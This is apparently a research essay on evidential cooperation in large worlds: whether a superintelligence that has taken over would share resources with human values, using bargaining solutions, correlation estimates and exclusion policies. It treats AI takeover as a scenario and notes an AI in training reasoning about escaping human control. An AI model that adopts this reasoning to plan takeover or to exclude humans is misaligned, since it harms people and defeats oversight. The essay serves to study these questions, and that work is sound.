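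In a blog post on three wagers, Treutlein used a similar consideration to recommend acting as if one correlates with agents who aren't exact copies. Finnveden cited the post to support his guess about *r*. A reader objected that agents who aren't copies may still share one's values, so acting on the wager may be no different from simply pursuing those values.

Whether the wager helps depends on what the AI is unsure about. Suppose it gives 10% credence to a *broad* theory, on which its correlation is 0.002 with agents who share its values and 0.0015 with everyone else. The other 90% goes to one of two sceptical theories. On the *copies-only* theory, it correlates only with near-copies, so its average correlation is 0.00002 with agents who share its values and zero with everyone else. On the *shared-values* theory, the figures are 0.002 and 0.0001.

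| The AI's credences | Average correlation, same values | Average correlation, other values | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% copies-only, 10% broad | 0.000218 | 0.00015 | 0.69 |
| 90% shared-values, 10% broad | 0.002 | 0.00024 | 0.12 |

An AI that thinks it probably correlates only with near-copies should still cooperate. In the million-agent example, sharing would bring its values about $4.55 and keeping about $3.18. If it does correlate only with near-copies, its choice is evidence about few other agents' choices, so it loses little by acting on the theory that it correlates more broadly.

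The shared-values theory is harder to outweigh because it gives the AI as much influence over its allies as the broad theory does. The AI would need about 42% credence in the broad theory for sharing to be worthwhile. The reader's objection therefore succeeds against doubts like DiGiovanni's, which the wager can't overcome. People would need positive reasons to think that a superintelligence's decisions correlate with those of agents well beyond its own kind before expecting much from it on this basis.

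## How unequal power sets the human share

Even if a superintelligence and its human partners could both gain from a deal, the deal might give human values almost nothing. Unequal power mostly affects how much humans get from a deal, rather than whether one exists.

Humans can qualify as partners and still receive a small share, because the stronger side can scale its help down. In Finnveden's condition for a deal between two groups, the sizes of the groups cancel out, and wealth works in much the same way. A superintelligence with a million times the resources of its human partners needn't give up the same proportion of its resources as they do. It only has to give an amount small enough that it still gains from the deal and large enough that they do too. If its resources double, that amount may stay the same, and human values then get half as large a fraction of them.

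### How distant agents could share a compromise

Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem. Each distant agent has to settle on a compromise without bargaining, and he thinks similar agents may be drawn to the same simple solution. In his model, each universe contains one player, whose *type* describes its values and what it can do for every set of values. A player knows its own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. The model also needs a *disagreement point*, which is how well each type does without a compromise. The obvious choice is the outcome in which all players pursue only their own values.

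If value adds up across universes, a player of type *t* can expect

what it produces for itself + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × (what a player of type *t*′ produces for *t*)

where *n* is the number of players and *p*(*t*′ | *t*) is the probability it gives to any other player having type *t*′. When *n* is very large, the first term hardly matters, so what counts, as before, is whether help from other types outweighs the losses through players of *t*'s own type. Doubts about whether a type reasons similarly enough enter the same sum. Treutlein argues that they have the same effect as believing that the type is rarer, so an AI could discount humans for being few or for being unlike it, and the arithmetic would be the same.

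His main result about weights concerns *Pareto optimal* outcomes, which nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. To reach one, all cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Suppose two cooperators weight paperclips and human happiness differently. At the margin, the first can turn one unit of paperclip value into two units of human value, and the second can turn one into five. If the second gives up one unit of paperclip value, human value rises by five. The first can then give up four units of human value to produce two units of paperclip value, which leaves both value systems one unit ahead. Such improvements remain possible until both cooperators trade the two values off at the same rate. The proof assumes smooth trade-offs, and where there are kinks, slightly different weights may do no harm.

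A superintelligence and a distant human civilisation that both cooperate should therefore put the same weight on human values. But the theorem doesn't determine that weight, and a high weight needn't mean a large share of resources. In an example that Treutlein adapts from Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility rises by one for every unit that either spends on her values. Spending *s* units on Bob's values in either place adds √(2*s*) to his utility, so returns diminish separately in each place. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets a utility of 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

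In the compromise Treutlein calculates, Alice and Bob each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice's utility rises to 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.85. Bob, the poorer of the two, gives Alice 3.15 units and gets only 1.85 back, but he still gains because spending on his values produces more utility when it is split between two places. Both maximise a weighted sum in which Bob's utility has about 1.9 times the weight of Alice's, yet his values get only a quarter of the resources.

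### Choosing among the possible compromises

Many compromises are Pareto optimal, so the parties need a way to choose one. Treutlein favours the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For a superintelligence S and humans H, it is the outcome that maximises

(*u*_S − *d*_S) × (*u*_H − *d*_H)

where *u* is a party's utility under the compromise and *d* is its utility at the disagreement point. With more parties, the product has one factor for each. Only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point are eligible. The formula also avoids having to compare human happiness with paperclips on a common scale. If S measured its utility in units a thousand times smaller, every possible product would be a thousand times larger and the same outcome would win.

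The Nash bargaining solution follows from a short list of plausible conditions, and also from models in which the parties take turns making offers and there is a small risk that talks break down. Treutlein thinks it is simple enough that agents in many parts of the multiverse will probably think of it. He notes that a Google Scholar search for it finds more than ten times as many papers as a search for its main rival, but admits that this may be because Nash is famous and published first. Its popularity among human economists is also weak evidence about what a superintelligence elsewhere would choose.

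Oesterheld suggested setting the weights by rescaling each utility function to have the same variance over the possible outcomes. Everyone then maximises the total. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, this gives all parties an equal chance of changing the result. It would suit humans well, since a weak party would have as much say as a strong one.

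Treutlein objects that normalising can leave a party worse off than no compromise would. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to raise player 2's by 3. Player 2 can't benefit player 1 in return, because its only alternative to pursuing its own values would make both worse off. Their utility functions already have the same variance, so maximising the normalised sum requires player 1 to make the sacrifice and player 2 to keep pursuing its own values. A superintelligence in player 1's position would have no reason to agree. Treutlein adds that updateless agents wouldn't agree either unless they expected to gain according to their initial beliefs.

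### Ninety-nine units against one

The following example doesn't come from any of these authors, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose one side, S, controls 99 units of resources and the other, H, controls 1. S could be all the AIs that have taken over worlds like ours, and H all the human civilisations that have kept control of theirs, in which case humans keep control about 1% of the time. A unit is worth 1 to the side that owns it and 3 to the other side if given away. Each side's relative correlation with the other is *r*, so each counts the help it receives at *r* times its full value. H gives its one unit and S gives *x* units.

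S gains 3*r* − *x*, so it accepts any *x* below 3*r*. H gains 3*rx* − 1, so it accepts any *x* above 1/(3*r*). The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains, so it sets *x* halfway between these limits.

| Relative correlation | Least H accepts | Most S accepts | Nash solution | Share of S's resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 1.67 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.08 | 1.1% |
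| 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.0% |
| Below 0.33 | – | – | No deal | 0% |

As *r* falls, the human share doesn't shrink smoothly to nothing. It is still about 1% just before the deal disappears.

The size of S's 99-unit endowment does not affect *x*. If S had 9,900 units, it would still give 1.67 of them when *r* is 1, and the human share would fall to 0.017%. If H had two units to give, S would give twice as much. The human share therefore depends on how much humans control compared with S. If keeping control took as much luck as the 75 coin tosses that Soares imagined, a deal might still exist in principle, but human values would get almost nothing from it.

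The common weighted sum doesn't determine how much S gives away here either. At *r* = 1, the sum that fits the Nash solution weights human values a third as much as S's own. Since a unit is worth three times as much to H as to S, the sum is the same whether S keeps a unit or gives it away. Treutlein recognises that several combinations of actions can fit the same compromise, though he expects this to be rare in practice.

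Other ways of dividing the gains give different amounts. Finnveden suggests that equal expected gains might be the most natural choice when everyone's gains are in dollars, but Treutlein points out that equal gains mean little when the parties have no common unit for measuring them. Lukas Gloor, writing for CLR, wants gains to depend on how common and how powerful a value system's supporters are. The Nash formula can account for power by giving each factor an exponent, here 0.99 for S and 0.01 for H. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead derived exponents equal to the prior probability of each type, which would favour humans if they were weak but numerous. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the main rival to Nash's, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain.

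| Rule, with *r* = 1 | Units S gives | Share of S's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, with exponents set by resources | 0.36 | 0.4% |
| Equal gains | 1.00 | 1.0% |
| Nash, with equal exponents | 1.67 | 1.7% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.92 | 2.9% |
| Nash, with exponents set by numbers, if 99% of the parties are human | 2.97 | 3.0% |

Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives humans more when their partner has more resources. H could gain 297 if S gave it everything, while S could gain at most 3, so the rule gives H nearly all there is to divide. The choice of rule changes the human share about eightfold, but no rule that S would accept can raise it above about 3%.

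Suppose each unit from S is now worth 100 to H, perhaps because S can satisfy many human wishes as a by-product of what it does anyway. A deal is then possible if 3*r* × 100*r* is above 1, so the threshold for *r* falls from 0.33 to about 0.06. At *r* = 0.1, H would accept receiving anything above 0.1 units, and S would accept giving anything below 0.3. The Nash solution is 0.2 units, or 0.2% of what S has, which H values at 20 units before discounting for correlation. Being easy to help makes a deal more likely but doesn't bring humans more resources. When *r* is 1, they get slightly less than before (1.51 units instead of 1.67), because the minimum they would accept is lower.

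Humans do much better if their own help becomes more valuable. If H's unit is worth 100 to S, and each unit from S is again worth 3 to H, the threshold is still about 0.06. But at *r* = 0.1, S now gives 6.67 units, or 6.7% of its resources.

### When extra resources matter less and less

These examples have sharp thresholds because every unit of resources adds the same utility. With diminishing returns, an agent that has been pursuing only its own values can usually help others a little while giving up almost nothing, since its last units added hardly any utility. Treutlein compares two cases in which two types of player have equal resources. In one, utility is the square root of the resources spent, so doubling utility takes four times the resources. In the other, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. The following figures are derived from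 his formulas, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case. "Gain" is the improvement over pursuing one's own values.

| Probability that another player is of the other type | Square root: share given away | Square root: gain | Logarithmic: share given away | Logarithmic: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

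In the square-root case, the share given away falls roughly with the square of the probability. Armstrong called this a "double decrease" because each side expects less help from the other type and also has less reason to give any. With logarithmic returns and huge resources, the share falls only in proportion to the probability. Low correlation has the same effect as low probability in this model, so a weakly correlated human partner could get about 1% with square-root returns or 10% with logarithmic returns.

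The human share depends most on whether the superintelligence values additional resources less as it gains more. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may value the last star as much as the first, so giving one away is always a real loss. An AI that wants a variety of things, or wants each region of space to contain a little of something, may have stars to spare once those wants are nearly satisfied. Diminishing returns for humans only make them easier to satisfy.

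### Beliefs and threats

A formula for dividing gains achieves nothing unless each side believes that its own cooperation is evidence of the other's. Treutlein models this with the *dependency equilibrium*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It is a set of beliefs about how everyone's choices are correlated, under which nobody expects to do better by acting differently. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium if each player thinks that, if she defected, the other would too.

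Treutlein proves that any compromise can be a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every type at least as well off as when everyone pursues only their own values. The Nash solution is one of a great many such compromises. In the example with 99 units and *r* = 1, S could coherently believe that the deal is 0.34 units or 2.9 units. The human share depends on which of these S believes, and the equilibrium concept gives S no reason to prefer the more generous one.

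A strong party might also try to improve its share by changing the disagreement point. In another of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each when they both pursue their own interests, but one of them has an option that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3. If the Nash solution uses that threat as the disagreement point, the threatening player gets 4.75 and the threatened player gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if neither cooperated. This outcome is still a dependency equilibrium. In the 99-to-1 example, suppose S could make things 2 units worse for human values without losing anything itself. At *r* = 1, using that threat as the disagreement point would lower S's contribution from 1.67 units to 1.33.

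Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much in ECL, because nobody makes an explicit threat and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. But he leaves open which disagreement point is right, so we can't safely assume that a superintelligence would start from the one that is better for humans.

### What humans could offer

People today control almost nothing by cosmic standards, so H's one unit can't be their present wealth. The most valuable thing they control may be the values and dispositions they build into AI, which can affect how an AI uses far more resources than its developer will ever have. Suppose a change in training makes an AI with 99 units 1 percentage point more likely to spend a tenth of them on other parties' values. On average, those parties gain 0.099 units, about a tenth of everything H has in the example, and the developer might give up very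 little to make the change. But the benefit is spread over many value systems, so S's values would get only part of it. The benefit also counts towards a deal only if the developer's reasons correlate with S's decision.

Humans could also offer the resources of civilisations that keep control of their future. Each one's aligned superintelligence may control as much as any AI that has taken over, so these civilisations are weak as a group only if they are rare. If their success rate rose from 1% to 2%, H would control about two units instead of one, and in the example with constant returns S would give about twice as much. People who work to keep control of AI therefore also add to what holders of human values can offer elsewhere, provided that those who succeed are willing to share. Their aligned superintelligences would probably correlate better with S than people do now, so this contribution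 is more promising than anything people could give directly.

Nguyen and Aldred observe that the partners with the most power to help us may be the ones we correlate with least. Misaligned superintelligences could do a great deal for human values, but our decisions give us almost no evidence about theirs. Near-copies of us in other Everett branches correlate strongly with us but have less power.

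A superintelligence doesn't face this dilemma, because other superintelligences are both its better-correlated partners and its more powerful ones. Humans therefore can't count on making up for low correlation by being useful, and stronger parties might do better in a coalition without them.

### Choosing before knowing who is strong

So far, S has known that it is the strong party. That knowledge can prevent cooperation. Suppose A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C. A and B can each give up 1 unit to make the next weaker agent 3 units better off, but nobody can help A. Once A knows its position, it has nothing to gain by giving. B can predict this, so it keeps its unit too, and C gets nothing. If the three had chosen a policy before learning their positions, with each equally likely to end up in any of them, all would have favoured giving. A would lose 1 unit, B would gain 2 and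 C would gain 3, an average gain of about 1.33.

An updateless superintelligence might decide how to treat humans as if it knows its values but sets aside what it has learned about its strength. It would assign probability *q* to its values having 99 units and human values having 1, and probability 1 − *q* to the reverse. Adopting a policy of giving when strong would be evidence that strong agents with human values do the same for values like its own. If returns are constant and a unit given is still worth 3, it should give whenever 3*r*(1 − *q*) is above *q*. At equal odds, *r* must be above one third, the same threshold as before. But S would then give all 99 units, since each is worth more to the receiver.

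Logarithmic returns lead to less extreme policies. Leaving aside the weak side's single unit, S should give human values this fraction of its resources:

(1 − *q*)*r* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

| Prior chance that S's values are on the strong side | Human share if *r* = 1 | Human share if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1% |

An updateless superintelligence could therefore be far more generous, but only if it initially thought humans had a good chance of being the stronger side. If it expected AIs to be the stronger side 99% of the time, it would give about 1% even with *r* = 1, which is no more than S gave as an ordinary bargainer with constant returns.

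The prior odds matter a great deal, and there is no agreed way to set them. An AI could set them as if it didn't yet know how often civilisations lose control, or as if it knew that but not what happened on its own planet. It could even set aside knowledge of its own values. It would then be choosing for every value system it might have had, which comes close to assuming impartiality from the start. Treutlein mostly evaluates deals after each player has learned its own type, to allow for players with different beliefs.

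Oesterheld argues that agents should make their decisions updatelessly, but a superintelligence may not do so. If it first considers the question after it takes over, it already knows that it is strong, and from its current point of view, ignoring that knowledge would only lose it resources. An AI still in training, by contrast, may not know whether it will ever escape human control. If it reasons evidentially and has universe-wide values, it could see a reason at that stage to commit to sharing with human values if it wins, because doing so would be evidence that humans who keep control elsewhere will share with values like its own.

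## Whether superintelligences could leave humans out

So far, a superintelligence has mostly had to choose between sharing with everyone and keeping everything for itself. Of its other options, the worst for humans is to cooperate only with other superintelligences. Under this *exclusion policy*, the AI keeps the partners whose decisions correlate most with its own and saves what it would have used to benefit the rest. In the earlier example with 890,000 other superintelligences and 100,000 humans, leaving humans out brought the AI's values about $3 more than sharing with everyone.

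That gain assumes that the AI's choice is just as good evidence about other superintelligences when it adopts the narrower policy. Because humans are a tenth of the agents who share the benefits, the AI does better by sharing with everyone if its correlation with the other superintelligences is more than about 10% lower under that policy. If a group would receive a fraction *h* of the AI's help and gives almost nothing back, the AI gains by leaving it out only if it keeps more than 1 − *h* of its correlation with the others. An AI that would have spent a millionth of its help on humans would have to keep more than 99.9999% of that correlation. Humans are therefore less likely to be left out when their share is tiny, although an AI certain of losing no correlation would still leave them out.

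### Soares's argument

In 2022 Nate Soares argued that decision theory gives a superintelligence no general reason to be kind to the people who built it. Matolcsi wrote *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* partly to answer him. In it, Matolcsi traces the hope that Soares rejected to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

Soares argues that agents who follow functional decision theory, or something like it, cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. He is responding to the belief that such agents are friendly to one another. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem would take both if they held $1 million and $1,000 regardless of its choice. It would also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock's move doesn't depend on its choice either.

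People who would release an AI regardless of what it did later are like that rock. Suppose they inspect an AI they only partly understand and guess that there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe. They release it because a quarter of the universe in expectation is more than they hope to get from the next AI. But an AI that intends to betray them passes the same inspection, and ends up with twice as many paperclips as one that shares. To give the AI a reason to share, people would have to base their decision on whether this particular AI would do so. Being somewhat better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones isn't enough. Soares adds that anyone who could read an AI's mind that well could probably build an aligned one instead.

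Soares also describes a version of the exclusion policy in which the AI puts a password in a part of its mind that an alien superintelligence could read but humans can't, and cooperates only with those who find it. The aliens might refuse to deal with an AI that treats humans this way, but Soares doubts it, because he sees nothing virtuous in cooperating with a rock. Their refusal would also deter the AI only if trade with them were worth more to it than the half of its reachable universe that it kept from the humans.

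Most of this argument concerns a bargain over releasing an AI, in which people try to check what it will do. ECL relies on correlation instead of inspection, but the AI still needs some link between its choice and what humans do. Local humans can't supply one, since the AI has already seen their choices. Distant humans who reason about correlation might, so the argument counts against them only if their link to the AI is too weak to make cooperation worthwhile.

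Soares himself notes an exception. If a tenth of an agent's opponents are rocks, and the other nine tenths cooperate only with agents who would cooperate with rocks, the agent should cooperate with rocks too. With the payoffs from the game against a copy, cooperating with a rock costs $1 and getting one of the other opponents to cooperate gains $1, so the agent should cooperate with rocks if it expects to meet more of those opponents than rocks. But Soares doesn't think most of the wealth in the universe belongs to agents who care how others treat rocks.

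Several readers replied that Soares had mainly refuted the hope of getting a large share. An AI that won't give up half the universe might still spend between a millionth and a trillionth of it on what living humans want. Soares thinks even one star system is too much to expect. A star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources an AI from Earth could reach, so to justify withholding it, the AI would need roughly as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide that people's choices didn't depend on its own. He thinks the AI could get this evidence by scanning people's brains and seeing that they had based their choices on something else. That is plausible for people it can examine, but it can't scan the brains of distant humans. One of his critics pointed out that a tiny share might also do little for people on Earth, because the AI could set it aside and still kill many of them in the conflict as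 it took over.

Other readers hoped that worlds where humanity succeeded would compensate AIs for sparing humans in the worlds where it failed. Soares answers that someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success shouldn't conclude that 20% of the branches starting from our position succeed, because the outcome may already be nearly settled in a way we can't see. He also asks why friendly civilizations would buy human survival from an AI rather than one of the many other things they could want, such as giant gold obelisks. He does think kind aliens might someday buy stored scans of human brains and give the people in them somewhere to live. He calls that relying on the aliens' compassion, and it doesn't require the AI to follow any unusual decision theory.

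People can't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives this as another reason to expect little from one. The lack of punishment matters for promises made on Earth, but it doesn't set humans apart from the AI's other partners in ECL, because two superintelligences in regions that can never affect each other can't punish each other either.

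### When two parties gain by dropping a third

Finnveden's method for finding a joint policy requires every participant to expect a gain. He admits that it gives the wrong answer in one game, where two players would rather exclude a third. Player *i* has a button that takes $1 each from *i* and *k* and gives $3 to *j*. Player *j* has a button that takes $1 each from *j* and *k* and gives $3 to *i*. Player *k* can give up $1 to send $1 to each of the others. Anyone can also transfer money to anyone else.

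| Who presses | *i* | *j* | *k* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| *i* and *j* | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three, before transfers | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

Players *i* and *j* can get $4 between them by cooperating without *k*, but all three together can produce only $3. If *i* and *j* each insist on at least $2, then *k* loses at least $1 and would have preferred that nobody cooperate. A deal that gives each player $1 satisfies Finnveden's method. But he thinks *i* is more likely to reason that if it cooperates with *j* and ignores *k*, *j* will probably do the same, which is all *i* needs.

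Finnveden suggests that *k* might accept that the others will cooperate anyway and press its own button, which might be evidence that they will compensate it. If each paid it 75 cents, *k* would lose $1.50 instead of $2, and the others would have $2.25 each instead of $2, so all three would be better off than if *k* held out. Finnveden isn't sure that *k* could reasonably believe this, and he doesn't know how to build the idea into a general method.

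The underlying problem is what Treutlein calls coalitional stability. A compromise is stable if no group of players could all do better by leaving it and making a deal among themselves. In one of his examples, players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units of utility for themselves, 2.5 each for players 1 and 2, or 2 for everyone. Player 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
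|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pursues their own values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The Nash solution gives player 3 the largest gain even though player 3 can do so little for the others. Players 1 and 2 can get 5 each without player 3, so they have a reason to leave. The outcome in the last row is stable, and player 3 is no worse off than it would be without any cooperation.

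In Treutlein's second example, three players who pursue their own values get 5, 5 and 15. Players 1 and 2 can switch to a shared goal and get 8 each, but player 3 was benefiting from what they did before, and its payoff falls to 5. No outcome gives players 1 and 2 at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, so no outcome is stable if coalitions can assume that everyone outside them pursues their own values.

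Treutlein proves that, when utility adds up across players, a stable outcome exists if coalitions instead have to account for outsiders making their own deals. The proof doesn't rely on threats. In this example, 8, 8 and 5 is stable by that standard because player 3 can no longer count on the 10 units it used to get from the others.

Humans usually resemble the player in the first example who is merely left out. Without a deal, a hostile AI that controlled Earth would use the Sun for its own purposes. If it uses part of the Sun's energy for a distant AI's purposes instead, people on Earth lose nothing further. A deal could still harm human values, putting them in *k*'s position, if it led the AI to produce something worse. For example, an AI that would otherwise have made only paperclips might create suffering minds because a distant partner wanted them.

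A player that the others leave out but don't harm has a better chance of joining the deal. Suppose the buttons that *i* and *j* press no longer take anything from *k*. Without *k*, they get $2 each and *k* gets nothing. If *k* also presses its button and each of the others pays it 67 cents, everyone ends up about 33 cents better off. Nobody gains by excluding *k* now, but *k* can't get more than $1, because its help adds only $1. Humans could join on similar terms if they added more than the others had to give them. In the example with 890,000 superintelligences, humans don't add that much.

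A commenter on *acausal normalcy* suggests that ECL implies one best compromise, and that anyone who departs from it leaves gains from trade unused. That would help humans if the best compromise had to include them. But a compromise can leave someone out and still use all the gains from trade. For example, when players 1 and 2 get 5 each and player 3 gets 3, player 3 can get more only if at least one of the others gets less.

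### When there are stronger agents

An AI that excludes weaker agents may be giving itself evidence that stronger agents exclude it. This is the best argument against the exclusion policy, and its strength depends on how powerful the AI thinks it is relative to other agents. In the ring of players from Oesterheld's section on whom to help, every player has someone who can help them, but in a hierarchy of power, nobody can help the agent at the top.

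Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit to make a weaker agent 3 units better off. The AI puts the probability that some stronger agent could help it in the same way at *p*, and its relative correlation with such agents is *r*. It should help weaker agents if

3 × *p* × *r* > 1

An AI sure that nobody is stronger has a *p* of zero, so the reply gives it no reason to help anyone weaker. The speed of light and the expansion of space limit how much any civilization can reach, so an AI that controlled everything within its reach, and had technology close to the physical limits, might well conclude that nobody anywhere is much stronger.

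Even a little doubt about its position can make helping worthwhile for the AI. Suppose it could be in any of the top *m* positions with equal probability, so that *p* is (*m* − 1)/*m*. When *r* is 1, two possible positions are enough. When *r* is 0.5 the AI needs at least four, and when *r* is 0.4 it needs at least seven. When *r* is one third or below, no amount of doubt is enough.

These thresholds fall if stronger agents can give more than the AI does. Suppose every agent spends a millionth of its resources on weaker ones, and a stronger agent has a thousand times the AI's resources. The AI could then get back a thousand times as much as it gave. If each unit is again worth three times as much to the receiver, the AI expects to gain from helping whenever *p* × *r* is above about 0.0003. But this assumes the stronger agent has only one weaker agent to help. If it has to divide its gift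 among a thousand, the AI gets no more than it would from an agent with roughly the same resources as its own.

Even if the AI is unsure of its own position, cooperation can unravel from the top down if the strongest agents know theirs, as in the chain of A, B and C. Cooperation survives only if the agents near the top are also unsure of their position or choose their policies updatelessly.

An updateless AI would keep to its policy even after learning that it is among the most powerful agents. However, that policy protects only the kinds of agents it thought it might have been. Suppose that, under its prior, it could have been a weak superintelligence but never a human. Its best policy is then to help weaker superintelligences and leave humans out, and it loses nothing by excluding humans because it never expected that it might be one.

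Some readers of Soares's argument hoped that an AI would reason as if it didn't yet know its own values and might turn out to have human ones. Another reader objected that an AI which already knows its values has no incentive to ignore them. If its decision to ignore them were strongly correlated with the same decision by others, it could use that correlation for ordinary ECL instead. The values it imagined it might have could also differ from those that distant agents actually have, which would limit the deals it could make.

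### How finely an AI can draw the line

The reply from stronger agents also works only if excluding humans is analogous to what a stronger agent would do to the AI. A stronger superintelligence could refuse to help humans and still help every other superintelligence. The AI's decision is evidence about agents who reason in the same way, so whether it should worry depends on its reasoning for excluding humans.

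Suppose a superintelligent AI leaves humans out because it would be worse off including them. Other agents who follow that reasoning will leave out anyone they would be worse off including, and this might include the AI. If all agents agree on who is useful, and each round removes the least useful tenth of those who remain, an agent in the middle of the original ranking is removed in the seventh round. If the AI stops after the first round because a later one would remove it, it is choosing its rule to suit its own position. Gloor calls this mistake superrationalizing, and the AI should expect others to choose their rules in the same way.

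If every agent helps only those at least as strong as itself, the AI gets help from weaker agents and from its equals, but not from the stronger agents that could help it most.

An even narrower policy could eliminate almost all the gains from cooperation. The AI might resolve to help only AIs that share its training history. Agents elsewhere who reason the same way would resolve to help only those who share *their* training histories. Each agent would mostly be helping others that already have its values, so even if the policies correlated perfectly, the result would be almost the same as if nobody had cooperated.

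Detail in a policy can also weaken the correlation between agents. Suppose a policy has ten clauses, and another cooperating agent has a 95% chance of settling on the same version of each. Only about 60% of such agents would arrive at the whole policy. If an AI loses 5% of its correlation by adding a clause that excludes humans, it benefits only if humans would otherwise have received more than 5% of its help.

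But the clause might not reduce the AI's correlation with other agents. If superintelligences everywhere tend to settle on helping only one another, then *including* humans is the unusual policy and the one with the extra detail. The 5% would then count against including humans. So a lot depends on whether agents would naturally settle on "only superintelligences".

There is a good case that the gap between humans and superintelligences is wide. Superintelligences may be able to work out the compromise, learn many of each other's values and carry out their part reliably, while people can do none of this well. There may also be few agents in between if civilizations pass quickly from human-level ability to superintelligence. A wide gap lets agents draw a line there without choosing it to favor themselves, and the AI would be well above that line. Excluding humans for this reason is much more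 convincing than simply dropping whoever is least useful.

But other ways of drawing the line also seem natural, and some would exclude the AI. One reader who disagreed with Soares proposed a mutual insurance pact among evolved minds, in which civilizations that kept control of their future would help those that lost it. Its members would have as good a reason to exclude artificial minds as the AI has to exclude minds that aren't superintelligent. An agent could also decide to help everyone who makes an honest attempt at ECL. Few people would qualify today, but some would, and so would an AI willing to cooperate on those terms.

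Superintelligences might disagree about which of them are partners. Another reader of Soares's argument imagined one agent that considers itself correlated with anything that tries to reason in this way, and a second that recognises only near-perfect simulations of its own code. The second agent would exclude the first, along with nearly every other superintelligence. An AI that accepts only very similar agents as partners has some reason to expect others to exclude it, since its decision is evidence that agents like it also set demanding standards for similarity.

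The exclusion policy is therefore most attractive to an AI that is confident of being near the top, expects a wide gap between superintelligences and everyone else, and thinks that others will draw the line at the same place. Such an AI might have no reason to treat people as partners. It would still have to cooperate with aligned superintelligences that hold human values, unless it narrowed the policy to exclude them too. That would be much riskier, because it would then be excluding other superintelligences for their values, and other agents would have equally good reason to exclude it for its own.
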